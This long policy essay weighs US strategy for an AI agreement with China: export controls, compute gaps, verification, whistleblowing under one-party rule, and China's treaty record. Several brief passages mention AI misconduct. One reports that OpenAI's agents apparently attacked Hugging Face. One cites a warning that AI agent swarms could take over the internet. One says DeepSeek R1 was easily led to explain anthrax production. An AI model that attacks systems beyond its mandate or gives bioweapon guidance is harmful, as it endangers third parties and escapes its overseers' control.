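Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an influential early version of the strategy in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he calls hopes for an early safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments that feared superintelligence would also realize that a few months' delay could leave them behind for good. Each would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to do the same.

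Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty would be as fragile as near-total nuclear disarmament, because a secret project might need only a few months' head start to win. In the 1980s each superpower had thousands of warheads, so one that secretly built more would have gained little. If both had disarmed almost completely, a small secret program could have given one of them an overwhelming advantage.

He therefore wants the democracies to build a lead of about two years. The United States could "cash in" part of it, perhaps by pausing for six months at a dangerous point or by moving computing power to alignment research. Once an American victory was clearly coming, Washington would offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and controls on the spread of dangerous AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of noninterference in its affairs.

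That guarantee would leave the Communist Party in power and respect Xi's red line on China's "path and system". Aschenbrenner proposes it even though he fears what a dictator would do with superintelligence. He sees one-party rule as a reason to stay ahead of China, but he doesn't think it rules out a deal.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, combines a similar strategy with a call to slow down. It proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. The democracies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

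China has no part in the first two steps. In the third, it would have to slow its own development and accept some form of verification. Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" (quoted in KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he thinks the democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead until China cooperates. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

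The controls would give the democracies more time for safety work. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the danger. The lead McGuire hopes for would be long enough to allow that delay, but an eight-month lead would not.

However, the United States cannot use the same lead both to put pressure on Beijing, as McGuire wants, and to give itself time for safety work, as Amodei wants. If it led by 20 months and slowed down by 12, its lead would shrink to eight months, at which point McGuire expects China to refuse to bargain. The lead might shrink by less than 12 months, though. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have weaker models to distill and worse methods to steal.

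### How far behind China is

Recent estimates are close to McGuire's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The Commerce Department's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro falls within that range. *America First* goes further, claiming that only one country can produce a frontier model. That is true only on a strict definition of "frontier", given how closely Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched its American rivals.

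A lead of a few months can still mean a large difference in capability. McGuire says that AI models are doubling in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead would make American models four times as capable as Chinese ones, and a 24-month lead would make them 64 times as capable. There is no agreed scale of capability, so these multiples are only a rough guide to why he values the extra months so highly.

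Bauschard, who teaches debate, asks what the United States is supposed to be leading in. The United States might have the best model while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. This matters for McGuire's plan because a lead on tests would not frighten Beijing unless it gave the United States some power that China could not counter.

The gap in computing power is much wider, though its size depends on what one counts. Most of the figures below are 2026 projections by the Institute for Progress, summarized in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten.

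| What the figure counts | American advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power that each side's companies produce in 2026 | About 50 to 1 | McGuire |
| Total computing power in late 2025 | About 10 to 1 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Computing power added in 2026, if smuggling stops | 31 to 1 | Institute for Progress |
| The same, if smuggling continues at its usual rate | 10 to 1 | Institute for Progress |
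| The same, if Washington allows large sales of advanced chips | About 2 to 1 | Institute for Progress |

McGuire estimates that China produces 2 percent as much as American firms do, but Chinese developers also use chips that they import, smuggle or rent. The scenario in the last row has probably not happened, because Chinese companies ordered few H200s when Washington allowed them to.

Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. At the same rate, a 31-fold advantage would give a lead of about one and a half to three years, so McGuire's estimate of 18 to 24 months looks plausible. But the rule also implies a lead of at least a year today, and most estimates are lower. Chinese developers seem to be closing part of the gap by means other than compute, probably including distillation. Chip controls alone might therefore produce a smaller lead than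 McGuire expects.

### Whether controls slow China or speed up its chip industry

Export controls probably slow China now and encourage it to make better chips later. McGuire notes that Chinese companies and officials have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on their AI development. They want Washington to lift the controls, which gives them a motive to say so, but they would hardly say it so often if the controls did nothing. Astral Codex Ten reports that China's access to compute fell sharply after Washington tightened the rules in 2023, and that China's best-known models relied mainly on stockpiled or smuggled American chips.

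Critics of the controls say China would have less reason to build its own chips if it could buy American ones. Alexander replies on his blog that Beijing wants self-sufficiency in any case and could use American chips while it developed its own. China's small orders for the H200 support his argument, but they also suggest that Washington loses leverage as Chinese companies' demand for American chips falls.

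A more awkward objection for McGuire is that a very large American lead could make self-sufficiency in chips Beijing's top priority, when today it may be only about fifth. Alexander rejects this as too clever a reason to sell chips to China. But McGuire's plan relies on alarming Beijing, and an alarmed government might put all its resources into chips before it considered a treaty.

The American lead is temporary. According to Astral Codex Ten, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, told ChinaTalk in 2025 that hardware would be the American advantage "for the next several years" (*Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*). Washington would have to use its lead to secure an agreement before China catches up.

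Aschenbrenner was less confident in chip controls. He thought China's older manufacturing process was good enough for AI and that China could build power plants faster than the United States. He worried more that Chinese spies would steal American laboratories' methods, or the models themselves, which would erase a two-year lead no matter how few chips China had.

Enforcement is another problem. Alexander says the Bureau of Industry and Security gets only about $50 million a year for its work on chips. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, an interview with McGuire, a loophole involving foundries, which make chips to order, was still open in June 2026 after an emergency change had closed another for overseas subsidiaries.

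### Whether a weaker China would sign

Weaker countries have sometimes accepted limits that left them behind. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to a fleet of large warships about three-fifths the size of the American or British one, partly because it knew that the United States could outbuild it. This is close to what McGuire hopes for. But to get the agreement, the United States, the stronger side, had to scrap ships it was already building and promise not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving. Aschenbrenner cites the treaty as a warning about limiting arms while technology is changing quickly.

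In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed international control of atomic energy. Being far behind did not persuade the Soviet Union to agree. It rejected terms that would have let the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were working, and it tested its own bomb three years later.

Iran's record is mixed evidence that pressure produces agreements. Under heavy sanctions, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015 in exchange for relief. In 2018 Trump abandoned that agreement and began a campaign that his administration also called "maximum pressure". Rather than accept stricter terms, Iran had raised its uranium enrichment from under 4 percent to 60 percent by 2021. The pressure had worked better when Iran could end it by complying.

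Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) similarly argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a deal that binds both sides. McGuire would keep export controls out of the talks, which would make it hard for Beijing to win relief from them by agreeing to anything. His plan would be stronger if Washington were willing to trade some of the controls for limits subject to inspection.

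Beijing may also be less afraid of falling behind than McGuire's argument requires. According to Astral Codex Ten, China already plans to trail in models by one or two years while it puts AI into factories, robots and weapons faster than the United States does. It wants to avoid a gap of four or five years. If that is right, Beijing is prepared to accept roughly the 18 to 24 months in McGuire's argument. That lead would alarm Chinese leaders only if they came to believe that superintelligence could make all their robots and drones irrelevant.

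China has shown some signs of fear. In September, for example, Chen Yixin, its minister of state security, warned about cyberattacks using American models. But neither this fear nor the November chip rule has led China to offer limits, although Xi went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting three days after the rule. McGuire could fairly answer that his theory is still untested because the lead has not widened.

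A frightened China might also attack. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Beijing could move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to matching human intelligence. Aschenbrenner sees the same danger and wants to offer China a deal partly to prevent last-ditch sabotage. But he would wait until an American victory was clear, when China would have the most reason to act. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes Amodei for ignoring this "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another.

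Beijing would also have to believe American promises. In McGuire's plan, China complies because it fears retaliation, but a China that far behind could not threaten the United States in the same way. Aschenbrenner's guarantee of noninterference has the same weakness, because a country with superintelligence could break it at will. Chinese leaders might accept a weak promise if they thought they were certain to lose, but they would probably keep competing if they still saw a chance of catching up.

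In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to an earlier Amodei essay, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial framing is unhelpful. Washington could drop that framing without giving anything up, though Beijing would still resent the chip controls.

### Whether Washington would still want a deal

The further ahead the United States is, the less it gains from an agreement. Under the invented payoffs from the discussion of binding limits, a government that expected 4 points from a race would prefer a mutual halt only if it put the danger above 5 percent. If a wider lead raised the value of the race to 5 points, the threshold would be 10 percent. McGuire's strategy could therefore make China more willing to sign but the United States less willing.

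Supporters can reply that the United States would still have reason to negotiate once it was further ahead. Terrorists could use a Chinese model to make a pathogen however good American models were, and McGuire agrees that reducing such risks will eventually require cooperation. The United States also proposed naval limits in 1921 and atomic controls in 1946 from a strong position. But Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and a president who believes that is unlikely to stop competing while the United States is ahead.

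Amodei's version has a similar problem inside the United States. American companies are usually only a few months apart, so one that slows down for long will fall behind its American competitors well before China catches up. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had postponed work on its next model. According to Freedom Bunker, the delay is at least six weeks, or about an eighth to a quarter of the lead Amodei describes. Google, by contrast, has released four new frontier models since mid-October.

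Amodei therefore wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build the next one. Without such a law, the United States could have a two-year lead over China and still use none of it for safety.

### Whether there is time

Even very effective controls would take time to produce the lead McGuire wants. If Chinese progress stopped today, an eight-month gap would take ten months to grow to 18. Chinese progress will not stop, so the wait would be longer. The table assumes that American progress continues at its present rate.

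| Speed of Chinese progress, compared with American | Time until an 18-month lead | Time until a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 16 months |
| Half | 20 months | 32 months |
| Three-quarters | 40 months | 64 months |

If the controls immediately halved the pace of China's AI progress, the United States would reach an 18-month lead in about August 2028 and a 24-month lead a year later. The controls would probably take longer to have that effect, because Chinese companies would keep the chips they already have.

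The United States would also have to keep developing AI at full speed for those years, which Amodei thinks is too dangerous. He wrote in September that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. If he is right, the most dangerous period could begin in 2027, before the American lead was wide enough to persuade Beijing to negotiate.

McGuire's supporters can answer that the United States would lose little by waiting if China would break any agreement it signed today, and that every month added to the lead is useful even if no deal follows. Their case is strongest if Beijing cannot be trusted to keep a bargain made on equal terms. Some Americans who share that distrust doubt that a wider lead would solve the problem, because they believe one-party rule is what makes China unreliable.

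## The case that political change in China must come first

Some critics of the Chinese Communist Party doubt that inspectors or American pressure could make it keep a serious limit on AI. They think the political system itself makes China unreliable, which suggests that an agreement should wait until the system opens up or ends. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A limit on AI works only if outsiders can check it and people inside each country report honestly on what their laboratories are doing.
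2. One-party rule silences the journalists, judges, whistleblowers and independent groups who would expose cheating in China.
3. The party treats international agreements as tools in a struggle with the West, and breaks them when that helps it.
4. No agreement to limit AI is therefore reliable until the Chinese system opens or ends.

There is also a moral argument that an agreement could make a repressive government look legitimate while AI is helping it stay in power.

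The conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that foreign inspectors and intelligence agencies could not make up for the missing journalists and whistleblowers. If inspectors could find and count all the chips themselves, it would matter much less whether Chinese newspapers were free.

### Who makes this argument

Few writers, if any, seem to have published the whole argument. The premises above combine claims from several people, who want Washington to be careful, to keep its distance or to win a wider contest with China. None of them makes political change an explicit condition for an AI agreement, so the claim that it must come first is an inference from their views.

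In Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, call hopes of cooperating with the Chinese Communist Party on AI "a fool's errand". They expect Beijing to offer cooperation on safety in exchange for American technology, sign agreements that slow the United States, break them, and then demand further concessions for complying. But they conclude only that cooperation "should be earned, not assumed", and the present government could in principle earn it without holding elections.

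Sean Durns, a foreign affairs analyst, rejects any AI "armistice" in the Washington Examiner article *No to an AI armistice with China*. He says that the Chinese Communist Party has lied about its nuclear arsenal, COVID-19 and its spy balloons. He also doubts that Washington would catch a violation, because China broke up much of the American spy network there about 15 years ago. Durns does not say what changes in China would lead him to accept a deal. His objections would presumably no longer apply if the country became easier to monitor, regardless of who governed it.

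Air Street Press, a technology investor's newsletter, opposed inviting China to Britain's AI summit in 2023 and wanted democracies to agree among themselves first. Britain invited China anyway, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit.

The Human Rights Foundation (HRF), an American group that supports dissidents, takes a milder position. In July, it urged policymakers to approach AI cooperation with "clear-eyed caution" and not to ignore Chinese censorship and surveillance, but did not ask them to delay (HRF, 2026). Its statement draws on *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026). Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, fears that negotiations could strengthen the Chinese system, but she calls some cooperation on catastrophic risks "not only desirable but necessary".

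Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, and Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House of Representatives' China committee, come closest to the full argument. In "No Substitute for Victory", a 2024 Foreign Affairs essay, they hope for a China "free from communist dictatorship" and call this "the only workable destination", as quoted in ChinaTalk's *What’s the Endgame for US-China?*. In the full essay, which Vandenbroeck reproduces in *Competition With China To Be Won*, they advise Washington to "hold out for a Chinese leader who behaves less like an unrelenting foe", but rule out "forcible regime change, subversion, or war". In *Pottinger and Gallagher Reply*, they respond to critics by denying that they seek "regime change" at all. They want Washington to stop strengthening the party and let communism "subvert itself".

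They say very little about AI in their essay. They list Biden's AI dialogue among the meager results of his diplomacy. They also write that a regime like China's "will never be a reliable partner", which suggests they would oppose a binding AI limit with Xi, though they never discuss one.

The Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, has published plans for a China without the Communist Party. Yu (2025), in *China after Communism*, calls a sudden collapse "not entirely unthinkable". The chapters cover American special forces, biological weapons laboratories, banks and a constitutional convention, but none is about AI. Planning for a collapse also doesn't mean refusing to make agreements until one happens.

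Chinese dissidents might be expected to argue that cooperation on AI must wait for political change in China, and some criticize the party harshly. Cai Xia, who now lives in exile, taught at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. In a remark that was not about AI, she told an online group that Americans "just don't grasp the evil of the CCP regime", according to The New York Review of Books.

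### Who would expose a violation

Suppose China has signed an agreement limiting AI training, and an engineer at a Chinese cloud company notices that 20,000 chips are missing from the list given to inspectors. An American in the same position could go to a newspaper, a member of Congress or a lawyer. The Chinese engineer might be imprisoned for contacting the inspectors, and would have almost nobody at home to turn to.

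According to Wang, the Chinese government has crushed independent organizations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labor activists since Xi took power in 2012. The authorities deleted the Tsinghua law professor Lao Dongyan's posts and suspended her social media account after she criticized state surveillance. The government also barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while it investigated the company's sale to Meta, which it later blocked. A chief executive who has seen this is unlikely to report a secret state project.

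People in China can complain about some things. Wang notes that internet users there discuss scams and job losses caused by AI, and that a court ruled against a company that fired a worker because AI could do his job. According to Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven*, the academics Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu argue that companies and social groups help shape China's AI rules. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path* similarly finds more collaboration between the state and business than top-down control. These studies usefully correct the idea that Beijing dictates everything, but a company that can lobby over a regulation still cannot safely tell foreigners that the government is breaking a treaty.

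The government's own regulators might not expose a violation either. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines whether a proposed 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI models would work under China's system of government. The proposal relies on independent national regulators, which China does not have. Local officials, who gain from growth and investment, might also help a favored laboratory mislead Beijing. During the antipollution campaign of 2013–2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air monitors.

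Beijing got around unreliable reporting by sending its own inspection teams. Central control can therefore improve reporting without a change of regime when the leadership wants the truth, but it would not help if the leadership had ordered the cheating. The same essay cites international inspections of China's civilian nuclear industry as a possible model and rejects the conclusion that an AI treaty with China is impossible. The nuclear precedent is limited because China is a recognized nuclear-weapon state and chooses which civilian facilities to offer for inspection.

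Free societies keep secrets too. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and the American press did not reveal that they were building an atomic bomb. A free press and independent courts make an AI project harder to hide for years, but they don't guarantee that anyone will reveal it in time.

### SARS and COVID-19

China's handling of two epidemics is the best evidence that its political system suppresses warnings other countries need. SARS, a deadly form of pneumonia, appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002, and COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in late 2019. In both cases, doctors and officials knew more than China told the outside world.

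| Date | What China reported | What people inside China knew |
|---|---|---|
| February 11, 2003 | 305 cases and 5 deaths in Guangdong | The first known patient fell ill on November 16, and provincial experts described the outbreak in a top-secret report in January |
| April 3, 2003 | 12 cases in Beijing, with the disease under control | One military hospital in Beijing had about 60 patients |
| April 20, 2003 | 339 confirmed cases in Beijing, up from 37 | The earlier count had left out many patients, including those in military hospitals |
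| December 31, 2019 | 27 pneumonia cases in Wuhan, with no clear sign of spread between people | Some doctors had seen a test result pointing to a SARS-like virus and were warning colleagues |
| January 3, 2020 | 44 cases, in the first details given to the World Health Organization (WHO) | A government laboratory had already sequenced the virus |
| January 11–12, 2020 | The virus's genetic sequence | Government laboratories had held the sequence for more than a week |
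| January 20, 2020 | The virus spreads between people | Six days earlier, the head of the health commission had privately called it the most severe challenge since SARS |

Individual doctors took serious risks to reveal the truth. In April 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, sent the hospital figures to two Chinese-language television stations. Neither broadcast them, but Time magazine published his account. Within two weeks the government had raised its figures and dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor. On January 3, 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the eye doctor Li Wenliang for warning his colleagues, and he died of COVID-19 a month later.

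After SARS, China tried to fix the problem by building an online system through which hospitals could report unusual infections directly to Beijing. When COVID-19 emerged in Wuhan, hospitals deferred to local officials, who kept early cases out of the system. This is evidence that a more open policy under the same party would not be enough, because the party had adopted one and it failed when it was most needed.

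China still responded faster to COVID-19 than to SARS. It took 12 weeks to report SARS after the first known patient fell ill, but Wuhan announced the new pneumonia within about a month of its first known cases. Beijing took another three weeks to confirm that the virus spread between people, a delay that would be far too long if an AI agent were copying itself across foreign networks. Delays also happen outside dictatorships. OpenAI was slow to identify its own agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face, apparently because it did not know rather than because it was hiding anything.

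Some critics claim more than the evidence supports. De la Bruyère and Picarsic, for example, write that COVID-19 "likely emerged from a Chinese lab" that received American money, but scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about the virus's origin. The argument about reporting does not depend on this claim.

Air Street Press cites China's suppression in the 1990s of reports that blood transfusions were spreading HIV, but democracies have hidden health disasters too. In Britain, contaminated blood and blood products infected more than 30,000 people with HIV or hepatitis between the 1970s and early 1990s. A public inquiry found in 2024 that governments and the health service had hidden much of the truth. British victims could campaign and sue until the state investigated itself, though that took decades. An open system seems better at correcting a cover-up than at preventing one.

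An epidemic is also an imperfect model for a violation of an AI agreement. In 2003 and 2020, much of the concealment came from officials protecting their careers, and Beijing eventually had its own reasons to find out what was happening. A secret AI project would probably have the leadership's approval. An outbreak also becomes known when travelers fall ill abroad, but a hidden data center would not be exposed this way. Both differences make an AI violation harder to detect than an epidemic. On the other hand, the WHO had no right to inspect and had to wait for permission to visit Guangdong, while an AI agreement could give inspectors that right in advance.

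### Agreements as tools of struggle

Honest reporting would not help much if China's leaders signed agreements intending to break them. Pottinger and Gallagher quote Xi as saying that China's contest with Western countries is "irreconcilable" and will be long and sometimes "very sharp". They also quote *The Long Game*, in which Rush Doshi, a China scholar who worked on Biden's National Security Council, wrote that China had "repeatedly reneged on its various tactical concessions".

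Neither quotation shows that China would break an AI limit. Governments in an irreconcilable contest can still keep an agreement that protects them both, and Xi's sentence is not about treaties. Doshi himself rejects Pottinger and Gallagher's strategy and supports talks on specific issues. China's record of keeping its security agreements is better evidence of whether it would comply than speeches are.

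De la Bruyère and Picarsic rely more on specific cases. In 2006 China signed a technology agreement that put a reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse at the center of its nuclear energy program. Entities tied to the Chinese government then stole data from Westinghouse while working with it, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. The case is a good reason to keep model weights and training methods out of any cooperation on AI. It is weaker evidence that China would break agreed limits on AI development, because China had a commercial motive to steal the data and would have no such motive to build an AI system it feared losing control of.

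A 2024 forecast that Beijing would trade cooperation on safety for access to technology has proved partly right. Chinese diplomats raised chip controls in Geneva, but negotiators left the controls out of the September 2026 talks.

The party's idea of "AI safety" is another reason for doubt. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines Chinese standards that require developers to filter training data and test what their models say. The standards protect users in some ways but put the regime's political security first. In a separate article for China Media Project, Alex Colville reports that the group easily got DeepSeek's R1 model to explain how to make anthrax. He advises foreigners to "expect China first, not safety first", but also thinks that China "has to be at the table". A Chinese official could therefore sincerely promise "safe AI" and mean something quite different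 from what an American negotiator had in mind. Negotiators could reduce this problem by defining limits in terms of chips or dangerous abilities rather than "safety".

### The moral argument

The moral objection would apply even if China kept every promise, so inspections cannot resolve it. Wang warns that treating Beijing's stated priorities as the concerns of all Chinese people risks "reinforcing the very system that suppresses those voices". In a KPMG survey, 69 percent of Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Wang cautions against taking this as consent, because the government censors criticism and punishes some critics.

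AI may also make China's political system harder to change. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Party's AI* (2025) describes how the party uses large language models to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. Law's *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) finds that powerful AI systems now support censorship by both the state and private companies. Wang explains why this control could perpetuate itself. Protesters have to find one another, communicate and act together, and surveillance makes each step more visible to the state. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026), she adds that the party's information controls are built into Chinese models and can spread as people abroad adopt those models.

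However, if AI is entrenching the Chinese Communist Party, political change becomes less likely the longer the United States waits for it. An AI agreement that depended on China becoming democratic might never come, and AI systems in both countries would grow more powerful in the meantime.

The effect of an agreement would depend on its contents. A joint effort against "harmful content" could help Chinese censors, but a cap on training future models would neither help them much nor hinder them, because existing models are good enough for much of their work. The cap would give Xi some prestige, but he already gets that from state visits and trade deals. Someone who believes that uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, including the people the party represses, will probably accept this benefit to the party, while someone who thinks that danger is remote may object to even a small one.

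### A more open government or the end of party rule

The weak version of the argument requires the present government to become more open, and the strong version requires party rule to end. Pottinger and Gallagher's advice to hold out for another leader falls between the two, though they hope communist rule will eventually end. They admire Reagan for first confronting the Soviet Union and then working with Mikhail Gorbachev, who was still a communist leader when he began glasnost, his policy of openness.

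| Change required | What has to be true | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The same government becomes more open | Present secrecy could hide serious cheating, and the party can tolerate enough openness to prevent this | Inspectors could catch serious cheating without such openness, or promised reforms keep failing |
| A new leader takes over the party | Xi is the main obstacle, and a successor could be more reliable | Xi keeps a costly, inspected limit, or his successors prove no more reliable |
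| Party rule ends | No communist government would keep such a limit, and the government that replaced it would | Communist governments have kept such limits, or the governments that replaced them have broken them |

The strong version is much harder to defend because it requires a prediction about an unknown future government. Doshi points out that the end of communism in Russia eventually led to Vladimir Putin, and that American aims "do not require China's political transformation", as quoted in ChinaTalk. A new Chinese government might also inherit hidden data centers and an army unwilling to disclose them, or lose control of both during a collapse. Supporters of the strong version would have to show that the party's hold on power causes the cheating, and that a strong, nationalist China without the party would not cheat too. Seeking political change would also have drawbacks.

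The epidemics support the weak version better, since they show that secrecy in China can delay a warning that other countries need. But openness about AI could mean only that inspectors may visit any large data center at short notice, that engineers may talk to them in private, and that China may not punish anyone who does. It would not have to include elections or a free press. Negotiators could write those demands into the agreement, so that China would have to accept them when it signed. The United States could delay its own concessions until inspectors had tested whether China was complying.

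## Whether China keeps the security agreements it signs

Access for inspectors and protection for engineers would achieve little if China agreed to them and then broke the agreements, as some critics expect. Durns, writing in the Washington Examiner, calls it naive to trust Beijing with an AI truce. McGuire calls China's arms control record "poor" but names no agreement that it broke. Some of Durns's evidence concerns other kinds of dishonesty, such as false economic statistics. A government that lies about its growth rate can still keep a treaty, so China's conduct after making specific security promises is better evidence.

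China has also avoided some promises altogether. It has never accepted a limit on its nuclear warheads, although its growing arsenal alarms Washington. American officials say the number of warheads has risen from roughly 200 to more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

### Nuclear and missile exports

China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in March 1992. The treaty recognizes it as one of five nuclear-weapon states, so it may keep its weapons but must not help other countries get them. It may export nuclear equipment only for use under safeguards, meaning international checks against military use. Inspectors visit the buying country, so Washington has mostly relied on its own intelligence to learn what China ships to places inspectors cannot enter.

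The first serious test was China's nuclear trade with Pakistan. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, for a laboratory outside safeguards. Beijing said it had not known of the sale, and the Clinton administration imposed no sanctions. In May 1996 China promised to give no more help to nuclear facilities without safeguards. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets export controls, in 2004, and later built power reactors in Pakistan that other members thought the group's rules prohibited. The reactors are under safeguards, and China said an earlier contract covered them. In its April report on compliance with arms agreements, the U.S. State Department (2025) does not question China's conduct under the NPT.

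China has a worse record on its missile pledges. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary arrangement that restricts exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. China is not a member, but in early 1992 it promised in writing to follow the guidelines, and Washington lifted sanctions. American intelligence reports indicated that China was shipping M-11 missiles to Pakistan by the end of that year. The M-11's stated range was about 280 kilometers with an 800-kilogram warhead, just short of the limit, but it could fly farther with a lighter one. In October 1994, China closed this gap with a second pledge that covered any missile "inherently" capable of exceeding the limit.

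In September 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, which China considered a breach of a 1982 American promise to reduce arms sales to the island. The missile shipments may have been partly a response to the sale.

Washington did not formally declare that Pakistan had received complete missiles until November 2000. Durns argues that American officials become too invested in arms agreements to admit that the agreements have failed. This case supports him, because a formal finding would have triggered sanctions that the Clinton administration did not want. When Washington made the finding, it waived the sanctions on China in return for a third Chinese pledge, which was not to help any country build nuclear-capable ballistic missiles. China published a list of controlled missile exports in 2002.

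The Chinese government has since stopped its direct involvement in nuclear-related proliferation and its transfers of complete missile systems, according to a May 2026 Congressional Research Service report summarized in The Washington Times (2026). But Chinese entities have continued to sell related goods, and American officials blame weak export controls. Rosa Hernández and Quinn (2022), in *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, report that the United States sanctioned three of these entities in 2021 over goods for Iran, North Korea and Syria. Beijing may be unable to control such sellers, or it may not be trying very hard. Washington would face the same uncertainty if a private Chinese laboratory exceeded a limit on AI.

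### Chemical and biological weapons

China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984. Only the chemical treaty has inspectors.

Under the chemical weapons treaty, China declared its former weapons production facilities and has hosted hundreds of international inspections, both at ordinary chemical plants and at sites where the Japanese army abandoned weapons in the Second World War. China has let foreigners check parts of its industry for almost three decades under one-party rule. The treaty also lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but no country has ever requested one, so nobody knows whether China would cooperate. In November 2024 the United States raised concerns about Chinese interest in toxins and drug-based agents.

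Much less is known about China's biological work. The U.S. State Department thinks that China had an offensive weapons program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, which would mean that it violated the Biological Weapons Convention for its first few years as a member. China has submitted the declarations expected of members every year since 1989, but has never disclosed such a program. The State Department also says that in 2024 Chinese military medical institutions did toxin research with possible weapons uses.

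The report finds that Russia and North Korea are violating the treaty. It says only that China's research "raises concerns" and that Washington lacks the information to tell whether China destroyed its old program. This is a weaker charge than critics often imply. The missing information also shows how little a country can learn about a rival's laboratories under a treaty without inspections.

### A disputed nuclear test

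China carried out 45 nuclear tests, the last in July 1996. Two months later it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which forbids nuclear explosions of any size. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it, so it is not in force, but both said they would refrain from testing.

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on June 22, 2020. Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026) describes this as Washington's first direct charge that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno said that China had muffled the shock by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity, a technique called "decoupling". The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) puts the alleged explosion at 10 tons. China called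 the charge groundless and a pretext for new American tests, which Trump had announced three months earlier.

Independent monitors have not confirmed the charge. The organization that runs the treaty's global sensor network at first said it had detected nothing consistent with a test (Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*). It later reported two very small tremors, 12 seconds apart, that were too weak to explain with confidence. Its network can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal with some features of an explosion but could neither confirm nor refute a test. Decoupling in rock weakens a signal by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 300-ton test could look like one of about 8 to 15 tons.

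China has made the dispute harder to settle. The Los Angeles Times reports an American complaint that China refused to allow seismic stations as close to its Lop Nur test site as the United States allows to its Nevada site. In 2020 the State Department also reported that China was blocking the monitoring organization's access to Chinese sensors, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*. But the treaty's rules for investigating small explosions apply only once it is in force, and the United States has not ratified it either. The accusation may be true, but the public evidence does not establish it.

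Contact between scientists might help with such disputes, and the two countries have tried it before. In the mid-1990s three American weapons laboratories began exchanges with their Chinese counterparts on how to verify arms agreements and protect nuclear material. In 1998 they held a joint demonstration in Beijing of equipment for guarding and accounting for such material. The program collapsed soon afterwards, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. American intelligence analysts also concluded that China had obtained secrets by espionage, but that it had help from other sources too. The scandal made the exchanges politically impossible in Washington, even though China's spying elsewhere had not broken an exchange agreement. A spying scandal could also end exchanges in which AI researchers compare testing methods.

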